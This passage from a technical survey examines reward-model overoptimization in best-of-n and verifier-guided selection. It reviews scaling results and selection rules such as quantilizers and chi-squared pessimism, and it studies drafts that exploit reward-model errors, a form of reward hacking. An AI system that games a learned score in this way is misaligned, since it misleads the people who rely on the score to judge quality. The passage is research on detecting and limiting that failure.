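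If the winner's curse is the only effect and noise is equal everywhere, familiar and unfamiliar drafts with the same score have the same expected quality. In the normal model from the previous section, a draft that scores 3.5 has an expected quality of 1.75 whether or not it resembles the training data. Extrapolation makes expected quality differ between familiar and unfamiliar drafts with the same score. If the error on unfamiliar drafts has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, an unfamiliar draft that scores 3.5 has an expected quality of only 0.7. If the standard deviation stays at 1 but the reward model adds one point to every unfamiliar draft, the expected quality is 1.25.

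However, unfamiliar drafts may be worse on average. If their average quality is −1 and the reward model scores them no differently from other drafts, the expected quality at a score of 3.5 is again 1.25. To separate the last two cases, the developer can compare the scores of familiar and unfamiliar drafts of equal true quality. The unfamiliar drafts will score higher if the reward model adds a point to them, but the same if unfamiliar drafts are only worse on average. With right-or-wrong labels, the developer can check whether unfamiliar wrong answers score higher than familiar wrong answers.

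### The first curves

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a generator on 7,500 of them, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a verifier to predict those marks. At test time, the verifier ranked new solutions to unseen problems, and they measured the solutions' true quality against the answer key.

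With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Performance rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which the researchers attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier had trained on the generator's own output, so ordinary proposals were familiar to it. This training did not prevent overoptimization, although it may have delayed it.

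In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers measured how the quality of answers changes as a reward model selects them more strongly. Human labels for that many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out 10 percent of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then selected answers with a smaller model and graded the selected answers with the gold model.

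For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which overoptimization reduces it. Both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If quality peaks at 100 drafts, 10 drafts give 86 percent of the maximum gain and 1,000 drafts give 92 percent. The gain returns to zero at about five million drafts. In this case, a moderate error in n reduces the average gain only slightly, and generating fewer drafts also saves computation.

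The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten drafts. With 100 to 1,000 drafts, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model, the stand-in for true quality, scored below zero. With 30,000 drafts, its top answer was about a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so it also ranked a wrong answer above the right one.

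The main weakness of the design is that all the reward models shared the GPT-3 architecture. The researchers warn that correlation between them might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want.

In the same experiments, a generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

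### What later sweeps added

The original experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They increased the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the largest gain across all values of n.

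As the paper's bound predicts, the gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that model, but the fits rule out linear growth. Growth was still slow when label noise flipped a third of the labels. More data of the same kind therefore raises the peak, but each further gain requires a much larger dataset.

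*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains why some curves turn and others do not by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Then 62 percent of answers scoring above 1 are correct, but only 6 percent of those scoring above 4 are. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers dominate the top because their scores vary more. The paper also derives a warning sign of excessive sampling that requires only the scores, although its theory mainly describes very large n.

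Even at moderate n, best-of-n selection may achieve little. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) covers best-of-32 selection with 14 scorers on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 70 combinations, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the same sample number, such as the 17th answer to every question. The best sample number was picked in hindsight, so the rule benefited from luck, and losing to it does not prove that a scorer is worse than random choice. The same data give some support to ordinary accuracy tests, because the scorers' ranking by pairwise accuracy closely matched their ranking by best-of-32 results, with a median rank correlation of 0.86.

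### Search that prunes unfinished answers

Some systems use the veto model before an answer is complete. In step-level beam search, the generator writes several possible next steps, the verifier keeps the partial solutions it scores highest, and the generator continues from those. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this method with plain repeated sampling, allowing each the same number of finished solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

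They used two generators with 7 billion parameters and two kinds of verifier. A value model predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution, but it trailed at 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook search with a value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

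The researchers also left one difficulty level out of training and then tested on it. For one of the generators, the table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 4 | Level 4, left out of training | Level 5 | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
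| Value model, 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Unfamiliar problems made the value model's losses clearly worse at 32 solutions and the process reward model's slightly worse. At 32 solutions, search lost far more on hard problems than on easy ones, although hard problems are where it is supposed to help most. Of the failures in search with a value model, 77 to 89 percent happened because the verifier had discarded every workable path at some step.

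Coverage somewhat favors repeated sampling, because a deployed system must still choose one of the 32 solutions. But search used more computation, generating eight continuations for every path it kept, and still did worse.

Pruning compounds errors because the search can't return to a discarded path. If the verifier has a 5 percent chance at each step of dropping every workable path, a workable path remains after ten steps 60 percent of the time, and after thirty steps only 21 percent of the time. In best-of-n, the verifier chooses only once, among finished answers.

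Small biases also accumulate, even when no single decision is disastrous. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator should write strings of "a" and "b" in equal proportion, but the verifier slightly overrates partial strings that end in "a". If it overrates them by 10 percent, the generator picks "a" with a probability of 52.4 percent at each step. Over 10,000 steps, this gives about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many.

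The VGB algorithm addresses this problem by letting the system undo steps. It moves at random through the tree of partial answers. It can add a step, with a probability proportional to the generator's probability of that step times the verifier's score for the result, or delete the last step, with a probability proportional to the score of the current partial answer. If the verifier overrated that partial answer, the possible continuations tend to score lower than it does. These later scores can correct the earlier choice because they make the system more likely to delete the last step.

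If every score is within a constant factor of the true value and the system can check finished answers exactly, the errors no longer grow with length. But the basic version needs more computation, because the number of moves needed for a finished answer grows roughly with the cube of its length. Without an exact final check, the guarantee is weaker. The experiments used toy tasks, a small model of nested brackets, and Python test cases from a model with half a billion parameters, so they do not establish whether backtracking is worth the extra computation in large systems.

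### Why unit tests have a ceiling too

Even a check that isn't learned can accept bad proposals. Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and provide little evidence about its behavior on others. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

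The researchers accepted programs using the standard HumanEval and MBPP coding tests, then checked whether they were correct using the extended tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Weaker generators produced more programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong. Many of these generators could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

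The ceiling follows from a formula that also appears, in the form of error rates, in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026):

share of accepted drafts that are correct = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Here p is the share of the generator's drafts that are correct, a is the share of wrong drafts that the check accepts, and b is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. The formula does not include the number of tries. Retrying raises the chance that some draft will pass, but not the chance that a passing draft is correct. Only a check that never accepts a wrong draft, such as a sound proof checker, avoids the ceiling.

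With a pass-or-fail check, quality levels off with more tries instead of falling, because there are no scores to favor the worst errors. More tries do harm only when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a check accepts every correct draft and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half the drafts for an easy question are correct, 95 percent of the accepted drafts are right. If only 5 percent of the drafts for a hard question are correct, 51 percent of the accepted drafts are right. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −4, and no answer 0, the average value over equal numbers of easy and hard questions peaks at two tries and becomes negative at eight. By then nearly all the easy questions have answers, so further tries mostly add answers to the hard ones.

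Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries was at most five for all four generators they plotted. With larger penalties, it could be zero. The best number varied between generators for reasons they could not identify, and a few tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

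### Tests on larger models

The curves in which learned scores keep rising while quality falls, or in which search loses its advantage, all come from small or old models, with generators of 1.2 to 7 billion parameters. Larger generators may write fewer absurd drafts, and larger veto models may recognize more of them, but a developer can't infer from this where quality will peak for a new pair of generator and veto model.

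*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tests a selector that compares candidate answers in pairs, and measures how often it fails when the pool contains a correct answer. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 produced no correct candidate for 57 percent of problems, and the selector missed a correct candidate on only 1.1 percent. The paper concludes that most errors come from the generator.

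The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, are less reassuring. GPT-5.2 produced a correct candidate for 28 percent of the questions, but the selector missed it on 12.7 percent of all questions, or almost half of the cases in which it could have succeeded. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the selector missed about a fifth of such cases. These figures do not show how the failures change with n, so they neither confirm nor rule out a peak.

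The selection method also matters at this scale. In *FineVerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered 45 percent of web-search benchmark questions correctly on a single try. When its pool contained a correct answer, checking each candidate in detail led to a correct choice 80 percent of the time. Part of the difference arises because the second figure excludes questions with no correct candidate, so a developer should compare such a figure with the accuracy of choosing at random from the same pools.

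## Choosing a selection rule that limits overoptimization

If a sweep shows that quality falls as the number of drafts grows, the developer can retrain the veto model or change the rule that uses its scores to select a draft. Changing the rule is quicker because the generator and the scores stay the same. Best-of-n always sends the top-scoring draft. Most of the alternatives in this section sometimes send a lower-scoring one, so a single overrated draft does less harm. The exceptions are choosing a better n and drawing n at random, which change only the number of drafts.

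In this section's running example, the shop's assistant has eight drafts, which score 0.95, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. In the first case, the top draft cites an invented clause of the returns policy and is really worth 0.10, while the other seven scores are right. In the second case, all eight scores are right. For simplicity, the generator can write only these eight drafts and is equally likely to write each. A random draft has an expected quality of 0.52 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Best-of-n with a large n always sends the top draft, so its expected quality is 0.10 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

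### Tuning the number of drafts

The simplest remedy is to keep best-of-n and choose n well. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best n from a set of drafts that have both scores and quality labels:

1. Replace each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate the true quality q(u) of drafts at each percentile.
3. Find the n at which average quality stops rising, and round it to a whole number.

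The average quality of best-of-n is the integral of q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹, because n × uⁿ⁻¹ is the density ratio at percentile u. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the equation that HedgeTune solves:

∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Suppose that a draft's true quality equals its score percentile for the lower 95 percent of drafts and is zero for the top 5 percent. The highest-scoring of n drafts then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This average is 0.45 for one draft, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.39 for 16 and 0.07 for 50. Choosing among more than four drafts therefore lowers average quality, even though the scores are right for 95 percent of drafts.

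HedgeTune needs true-quality labels for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge, or a reward model that needs too much compute for routine use, can supply them. The calibration is only as good as the model that supplies the labels, and the developer has to repeat it when the generator or the veto model changes. Solving the equation can also give the wrong answer, because the solution may be a low point of the curve or one of several turning points. Plotting the whole curve avoids this error. A single n for all prompts will also be too large for some and too small for others.

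### Softmax selection

Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ is the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n.

With λ = 5, the eight drafts get weights of 115.6, 54.6, 42.5, 33.1, 20.1, 12.2, 7.4 and 4.5, which sum to 290. The top draft has a 115.6/290, or 40 percent, chance of being selected. The average score of the selected draft is 0.80, which is also its expected quality if all scores are right. If the top draft is really worth 0.10, the expected quality drops by 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, to 0.46.

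The developer has to set both n and λ. For a fixed n, HedgeTune searches for the λ at which quality and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected drafts. The developer can keep raising λ as long as higher-scoring drafts among those selected are still better on average. If higher scores go with lower quality across the whole range of scores, the best setting is λ = 0, which means sending a random draft. This calibration uses the same kind of labels as tuning n.

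Softmax selection is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the reward model gave the top draft 2.0 instead of 0.95, its probability would rise from 40 to 99 percent, even though the ranking would be the same. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to percentiles. With percentiles and many drafts, the top density ratio is close to λ once λ is about 4 or more.

Softmax weighting over everything the generator can write achieves the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence. But a small KL divergence does not rule out severe overoptimization when scores have heavy tails. Huang and colleagues add that in some cases no value of λ achieves the best possible guarantee on expected quality.

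### A random number of drafts

Soft best-of-n only approximates softmax weighting over everything the generator can write. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as a closer approximation with one setting, μ. The system draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. With percentile scores, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same average score.

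However, ordinary best-of-n is already close to that minimum. Best-of-4 has an average score percentile of 0.80 and a KL divergence of 0.636, while the minimum for that average is 0.617. Best-of-Poisson needs about 4.7 drafts on average to reach the same percentile. The number of drafts also varies from prompt to prompt, and at μ = 15, most prompts get between 9 and 24.

The rule protects against wrong scores no better than best-of-n does. Its maximum density ratio is μ + 1, so it overoptimizes as μ grows, and tuning μ takes the same labels as tuning n. Its main advantage is that μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number. It also closely approximates the result of training a generator with a KL penalty, so a developer can try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each.

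### Drawing from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a rule that needs no exponentials. The system draws n drafts, keeps the top 1/M by score, and sends one of those at random. With M = 4, it keeps the two drafts that score 0.95 and 0.80. The expected quality is 0.88 if both scores are right and 0.45 if the top draft is overrated.

This rule can make a draft at most M times as common, however large n is. Under best-of-n the cap is n, so it rises with every extra draft. For the same cap, the top-fraction rule also selects higher-scoring drafts on average. A random draft from the top quarter is at the 87.5th percentile on average, compared with the 80th for best-of-4. In the earlier example, where the top 5 percent of drafts are worthless, the best setting is to draw from the top 31 percent, which gives an average quality of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best choice of n.

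Sriraman and Block prove that

loss in win rate ≲ M × e + shortfall + 1/n

As before, e is the reward model's pairwise error. The shortfall is the part of the comparator's behavior that the rule cannot match because it can make no draft more than M times as common. Extra drafts only shrink the last term, so they never weaken the guarantee. M still needs tuning on labeled drafts, because a large M brings back overoptimization and a small one underuses good scores. If n is no larger than M, the rule keeps a single draft and is the same as best-of-n.

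Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed the same rule in 2015 under the name quantilizer. She was concerned about agents whose score leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction by expected score.

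Her argument assumes a hidden cost that the score doesn't measure. Nobody knows which actions carry the cost, but its average over the base distribution is limited. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent makes no action more than ten times as common as in the base distribution, so its expected cost is at most ten times that average. A rule that made some action more common than that could exceed this limit, because that action might carry all the cost. Among the rules that stay within the tenfold cap, the quantilizer gets the highest average score, because it makes the top actions ten times as common and drops the rest.

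The argument lets the shop set M without labeling any high-scoring drafts. If one ordinary draft in 10,000 reveals another customer's address, then M = 10 limits the rate among sent answers to one in 1,000. The shop only has to measure how often its ordinary drafts do this, although measuring such a low rate takes a large random sample.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the generator's ordinary drafts. If 5 percent of those drafts are harmful, up to 50 percent of selected drafts can be harmful when M = 10. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. When a system picks from the top tenth at each of three steps, a particular harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as common. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

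A 2019 essay, *when to use quantilization*, examines Taylor's assumption that effects the score leaves out can only be harmful. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, taking the top action or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee, because ordinary actions might include large gains that offset large losses, and selection could keep the losses and discard the gains. For a chat assistant, Taylor's assumption seems reasonable for privacy violations but less so for general helpfulness, where an unusual answer may be better than its score.

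### Chi-squared pessimism

InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, is the method mentioned earlier that achieves the best possible guarantee on expected quality. It works as follows:

1. Draw n drafts and score them.
2. Find a cutoff c such that the average of max(score − c, 0)/β over the drafts is 1. Each draft's value in this average is its weight, or target density ratio.
3. Go through a second batch of n drafts in order, accepting each with probability (score − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score. A draft that scores below c has no chance.
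4. Send the first accepted draft. If the system accepts none, send one spare draft without selection.

The setting β controls how cautious the rule is. With β = 0.3, the eight drafts' distances above the cutoff must average 0.3 and so sum to 2.4, with any draft below the cutoff counting as zero. If all eight were above it, the cutoff would be (5.00 − 2.4)/8 = 0.325, but the last draft scores only 0.30, so it gets no weight. The cutoff for the other seven is (4.70 − 2.4)/7 = 0.329. The top draft's weight is (0.95 − 0.329)/0.3 = 2.07, which divided by eight gives a probability of 26 percent. If all scores are right, the expected quality is the probability-weighted average score, 0.76. If the top draft is overrated by 0.85, the expected quality falls by 0.26 × 0.85 to 0.54.

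The rule maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which grows with A, the average density ratio of the selected drafts. The reward model's average error on those drafts is at most ε × √A, where ε is its typical error on ordinary drafts. The penalty therefore limits the effect of these errors by limiting A, even if no one knows which drafts the model misjudges. The rule's pessimism depends on how rare high scores are, not on whether a draft looks unfamiliar.

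The ideal β is ε/√C, where C is the coverage coefficient from the earlier bound. If the typical error ε is 0.05 and C is 50, β is about 0.007 and the method needs roughly 1,500 drafts, up to a constant factor. Developers rarely know ε or C, so in practice they have to choose β using labeled drafts. They can then set n as high as the budget allows, because the guarantee for a fixed β does not weaken as n grows. Measured quality may still fall from an early peak, but not below the guaranteed level.

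Unlike best-of-n, chi-squared pessimism fails when the reward model ranks the top drafts correctly, because it needlessly sends worse ones. Huang and colleagues show a math problem on which a strong reward model scored every wrong answer below its best right one. With enough drafts, best-of-n would always answer that problem correctly, and pessimism can only hurt. Chi-squared pessimism also uses the size of the scores, so they need a fixed scale. Sriraman and Block prove that it can do far worse on win rate than the top-fraction rule, even when both have their best settings.

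### Comparing the rules on the eight drafts

The table adds two settings to those worked out above, drawing from the top half and best-of-2.

| Rule | Density ratio of the top draft | Expected quality if the top draft is overrated | Expected quality if all scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-n, large n | 8 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Top quarter | 4 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
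| Softmax, λ = 5 | 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Top half | 2 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The top-quarter and softmax rules do worse than a random draft when the top draft is overrated, so switching from best-of-n to a gentler rule does not guarantee a better result than choosing at random. Much of the difference between the rows comes from the rules' settings. For example, the top-quarter rule looks riskier than chi-squared weighting, but the top-half rule does better than chi-squared weighting in both columns.

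Taylor's argument explains the strong result for the top half, since the error is in the score of the draft that every rule weights most heavily. The shape of the rule matters when the error is in another draft's score. If the draft that scores 0.70 were the one really worth 0.10, chi-squared weighting would give 0.67 and the top half 0.65, because the top-half rule sends that draft as often as the best one.

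### Adapting the rule to each prompt

All the rules so far use the same setting for every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a rule that moves between softmax and chi-squared weighting according to how the scores for a prompt are spread near the top. The system normalizes the scores to lie between 0 and 1, sorts them, and uses the K highest to calculate the Hill estimator, a standard measure of the tail of a distribution:

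κ = average over the top K drafts of log[(1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − draft's score)]

It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a pivot that the developer chooses. Each draft gets a weight of [1 + (α − 1) × score/λ] to the power 1/(α − 1), where dividing by λ replaces multiplying by the inverse temperature. Near α = 1 the weights grow exponentially with the score, as in softmax selection, and at α = 2 they grow linearly.

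Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" in an unusual sense. Their scores have a maximum, and a heavy tail (a large κ) means that many drafts score close to it. They argue that the rule should be cautious in that case because greedy weighting is risky, but that greedy weighting is needed to find the good drafts when high scores are rare. In the eight-draft example, the top two drafts give a κ of (log 5 + log 1.25)/2 = 0.92. With a pivot of 0.1, α is 1.90, which is near the cautious end.

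But α depends only on the scores, whose shape can suggest how much harm greedy selection might do but not whether the top scores are wrong. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 drafts, and scores that form several clusters can distort it. Computing κ requires no quality labels, but choosing λ, K and the pivot requires some validation.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rule with three generators and four reward models on math and multiple-choice questions, using 1 to 1,024 drafts. They also tested it on open-ended instructions, using a stronger reward model as a substitute for true quality. Best-of-n and softmax selection often improved at first, then got worse as the number of drafts grew. Chi-squared pessimism avoided this decline but leveled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than chi-squared pessimism and stayed there.

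The comparison may understate what chi-squared pessimism can do, because Hsu and colleagues write its weights as proportional to the score, without the cutoff that Huang and colleagues subtract. Weights without the cutoff are very cautious at any setting. In the eight-draft example, they would never make the top draft more than 1.5 times as common, while weights with the cutoff make it 2.1 times as common at β = 0.3 and even more common at smaller values of β.

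### Tests with real reward models

Huang and colleagues compared chi-squared pessimism with best-of-n on the GSM8K math problems, using 8,192 drafts per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single random answer. OASST is a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is a much stronger one built on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Generator | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-n | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
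|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection for all four generators, while pessimism did slightly better than no selection. With the strong reward model, pessimism scored about ten points lower than best-of-n for Mistral-7B and about one point or less lower for the others, a difference within the margin of error.

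The comparison is tilted toward pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for each pairing but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as pessimism. They suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong, which suits best-of-n. But Sriraman and Block write that, in the same results, tuned best-of-n mostly gave better answers or needed fewer drafts.

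To test softmax selection under controlled conditions, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set true quality equal to the score, except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. When only the top 5 percent were misleading in this way, softmax selection with the best λ gave about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-n once n reached around 50. At n = 50, best-of-n picks a misleading response 92 percent of the time. A smaller n would probably have avoided part of that loss, so the result is stronger evidence for tuning than for softmax itself.

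They also trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. They used the small models to select among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, a good choice of n, μ or λ avoided the decline. Some small models' scores conflicted with true quality throughout, and for those it was best not to select.

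### Whether the gentler rules give up too much

By design, each of the gentler rules sometimes passes over the best draft. If all eight scores are right, chi-squared weighting lowers expected quality from 0.95 to 0.76. A developer with a good reward model may see this as generating many drafts and then ignoring their scores.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the top draft is overrated. If this happens on a share s of prompts, the expected quality in the example is 0.95 − 0.85s for best-of-n, 0.875 − 0.425s for the top quarter and 0.80 − 0.21s for the top half. Of the three, best-of-n has the highest expected quality when s is below 18 percent, the top quarter when s is between 18 and 35 percent, and the top half when s is higher. The developer can estimate s by labeling the top-scoring draft for each of a few hundred prompts.

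Defenders of the gentler rules can reply that a small fixed n also gives up gains. In the example, best-of-2 scores 0.54 and 0.74, almost the same as chi-squared weighting. A developer who stops at a few drafts because quality falls later has already accepted this kind of loss, and has less control over it. In that case, n sets both the amount of computing and the exposure to the reward model's errors. Going from best-of-2 to best-of-3 raises the top draft's density ratio from 1.9 to 2.6, with no setting in between. If someone later doubles n because computing has become cheaper, the exposure rises too, unless they use a gentler rule with M or β fixed.

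This reply shows that the gentler rules need not be more wasteful than a small n, but not that they give better answers. Tuned best-of-n roughly kept up with the gentler rules in the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever quality does not have to hold up as n grows. In practice, the gentler rules mostly protect against an n that is too large, which matters most when the developer cannot retune often.

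No rule in this section can distinguish a draft with an invented clause from one with a real clause if both have the same score. Distinguishing them requires extra information about the drafts, such as a penalty for being unlike the training data.

### Matching the rule to the system

The developer can compare all these rules using the labeled pools from a sweep, without generating new drafts, by calculating or simulating how often each rule would send each draft. The labels have to cover the whole score range, since softmax and chi-squared weighting sometimes send drafts with middling scores.

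- Best-of-n with a tuned n suits systems that draw up to a few dozen drafts and keep n fixed. It also suits larger n if the sweep shows that quality is still rising.
- Drawing from the top fraction is the better default when n may change after tuning, for example with server load. It is also the natural choice when the main worry is a rare harm whose rate among ordinary drafts is known, because that rate determines M.
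- Chi-squared pessimism makes sense when average quality matters more than the win rate, a few large errors could dominate that average, the scores have a stable scale, and the budget allows hundreds or thousands of drafts.
- Softmax selection on percentiles is useful when the developer wants to adjust the strength smoothly or wants varied outputs. Best-of-Poisson is mainly useful for previewing what training with a KL penalty would do.
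- Best-of-Tails is worth testing when each prompt gets hundreds of drafts and the spread of scores differs widely between prompts. With fewer than 50 drafts, a fixed rule is safer.

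## Detecting proposals the veto model cannot judge

The selection rules in the previous section treat two drafts with the same score alike. A rule can do better if it also has an estimate of how reliable each score is. In the example of the eight drafts, suppose a detector gives the draft with the invented clause an uncertainty of 0.40 and every other draft 0.10. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score leaves that draft with 0.55 and the runner-up with 0.70, so the shop sends the runner-up, whose quality is 0.80. The best rule in the earlier comparison had an expected quality of 0.59 in this case.

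The detector can also be wrong. If the top draft is unusual but worth 0.95, the shop loses 0.15 by passing it over. If the draft is bad, the shop gains 0.70. The penalty therefore helps on average when more than about 18 percent of the top drafts it displaces are bad.

### Penalizing, rejecting and escalating

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty only changes how the drafts for one question rank against each other. When the shop starts to sell medicines, every draft about them may be equally unfamiliar to the reward model. The penalties are then equal, so the shop sends the same draft as it would without them. The system therefore has to reject any draft whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, whatever its score, and use its fallback if none remain.

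The third option is to send the doubtful draft to a slower and better judge. In best-of-n this adds little work, because only the drafts near the top need a second check. The shop can score all sixteen drafts with the reward model and call the slower judge only when the leading draft's score is uncertain.

A language model used as the judge needs an uncertainty estimate too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes between methods that derive this estimate from the judge's token probabilities and methods that ask the judge repeatedly and measure how consistent its verdicts are. Asking repeatedly shows when the verdicts vary, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

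### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of veto models that score the same proposal, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score (worst case)
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

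Suppose five reward models give the draft with the invented clause 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0, and score a sound draft close to 2. Ranking by the mean puts the draft with the invented clause first, 2.6 to 2.0. Ranking by the lowest score puts the sound draft first, and so does applying the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces 2.6 to about 1.1.

Reward-model scores have no fixed zero point, so the developer has to give the ensemble's members a common one before comparing their scores. One member might score three drafts 1, 2 and 3 while another scores them 11, 12 and 13, although the two agree completely on how the drafts compare. In best-of-n, the developer can subtract each member's average score over the drafts for a question from that member's score for each draft. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead solved the problem during training, with a small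 penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a generator with 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the proxy for true quality. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization over this range, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

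Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best draft out of 16 more than half the time.

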